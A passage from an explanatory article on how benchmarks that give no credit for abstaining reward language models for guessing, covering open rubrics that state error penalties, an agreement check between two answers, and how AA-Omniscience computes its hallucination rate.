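o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting just 0.09 points per error would reverse the ranking. Deducting a full point per error would put both models below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat them.

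Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests from four leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for abstaining and so always favour a guess. The exception, WildBench, scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets a 5 or 6, so a partly made-up answer may beat an honest refusal.

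Some tests also measure calibration. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, asks each model how confident it is in its answers and compares that confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that this does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error. Withholding those answers would be better, particularly for readers who ignore confidence scores.

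### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which the question states how the grader will score errors and abstentions, as human exams often do. When they told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction.

The change also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. It attempted about 62 more questions out of every 100 and got about six more right. The answers it had withheld would therefore have been right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it had given.

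In a larger experiment, they tested four models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they disagree, it abstains. Their published scores imply the following results when the question says nothing about penalties:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the agreement check | Wrong with the agreement check |
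|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to rank high on an ordinary leaderboard would leave the check out.

They then repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. The next table gives the scores, in points per 100 questions, with 1 point deducted for each error.

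| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with the agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

All four models scored better when told the penalty, and the agreement check raised their scores further. With one exception, every increase in the stated threshold also made the models abstain more. But they were still badly overconfident. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the agreement check. Stating a penalty tells a model how careful to be, but it doesn't improve the model's estimate of whether it is right.

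The check also improved scores on questions that set no penalty for errors. Abstaining had no benefit there, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. This result shows that a second attempt can help a model guess, but it isn't evidence for abstention.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Tests with unstated penalties would be closer to real use, and could measure whether a model is more careful about a dosage than an acronym without being told to be. But the graders would have to decide how serious each kind of error is.

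The scoring also sorts replies only into correct answers, errors and abstentions. "Probably 1987, but I'm not sure" is often the most useful reply, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A more basic limitation is that the experiment didn't train any models. It shows that stating a penalty changes what existing models do and which techniques look worthwhile. It remains to be tested whether models would fabricate less in everyday use if developers selected and trained them with open rubrics.

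### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

A widely cited leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, already penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error loses 1 point and the implied confidence threshold is 50%. When the test launched, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

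Models have improved a lot since. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at the start of November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

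The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Its formula is

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

so it gives the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. The published figures imply the following approximate results, which may not add up to 100% because of rounding:

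| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly correct | 37% | 10% |
| Main score | 54 | 46 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 11% | 69% |

A reader who took "69%" to mean that most of Claude Fable 5.1's answers are false would be badly mistaken, since it answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly. But when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, while Gemini 4 Carbon usually didn't. By the scoring rule at the start of this section, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice if an error costs less than about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if it costs more. (Another Claude model may answer some questions in Claude Fable's place. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the share at 9%.)

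Under this formula, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns a new answer. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong and abstains on ten. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then learns the answer to one of those ten questions, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%, although it makes no more errors than before. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

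The rate has both risen and fallen between model generations. On the older version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, which raised its rate by 14 points to 50%, although its main score improved by seven points.

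Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, because a model that guesses loses points on a ranking that developers care about. But because the index uses the hallucination rate, the model that learned one more answer would earn slightly fewer points from this test, 8.35 out of 15 instead of 8.36.

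### "I don't know" and an empty result

A database returns an empty result only when no row matches the query. The same query on the same data always gives the same result, and nobody has to choose a confidence threshold. A database therefore doesn't face the trade-off between coverage and errors, because it can return every matching row without returning any it doesn't contain.

A language model's "I don't know" depends on an estimate of whether it can answer, and that estimate can be too low or too high. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions correctly under normal instructions and 46% when told that errors would not be penalized, so it had been declining some questions it could answer. DeepSeek-V3 made the opposite mistake when it guessed at Kalai's birthday instead of abstaining. The estimate can also change with the wording of the question or between attempts. Unlike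 an empty database result, which shows that the table has no matching row, "I don't know" doesn't show that the fact was missing from the training data.

The database's advantage is limited to exact matches. If a user types "Kallai", the database may return nothing even though it holds a row for "Kalai", while a language model will probably recognize the name. People may also conclude from an empty result that the thing doesn't exist, which is how the airline's missing Chicago flight became a false "no". A model that replies "I don't know" doesn't imply this, but one that replies "There is no such flight" has not abstained, and it needs a complete timetable to support its claim.
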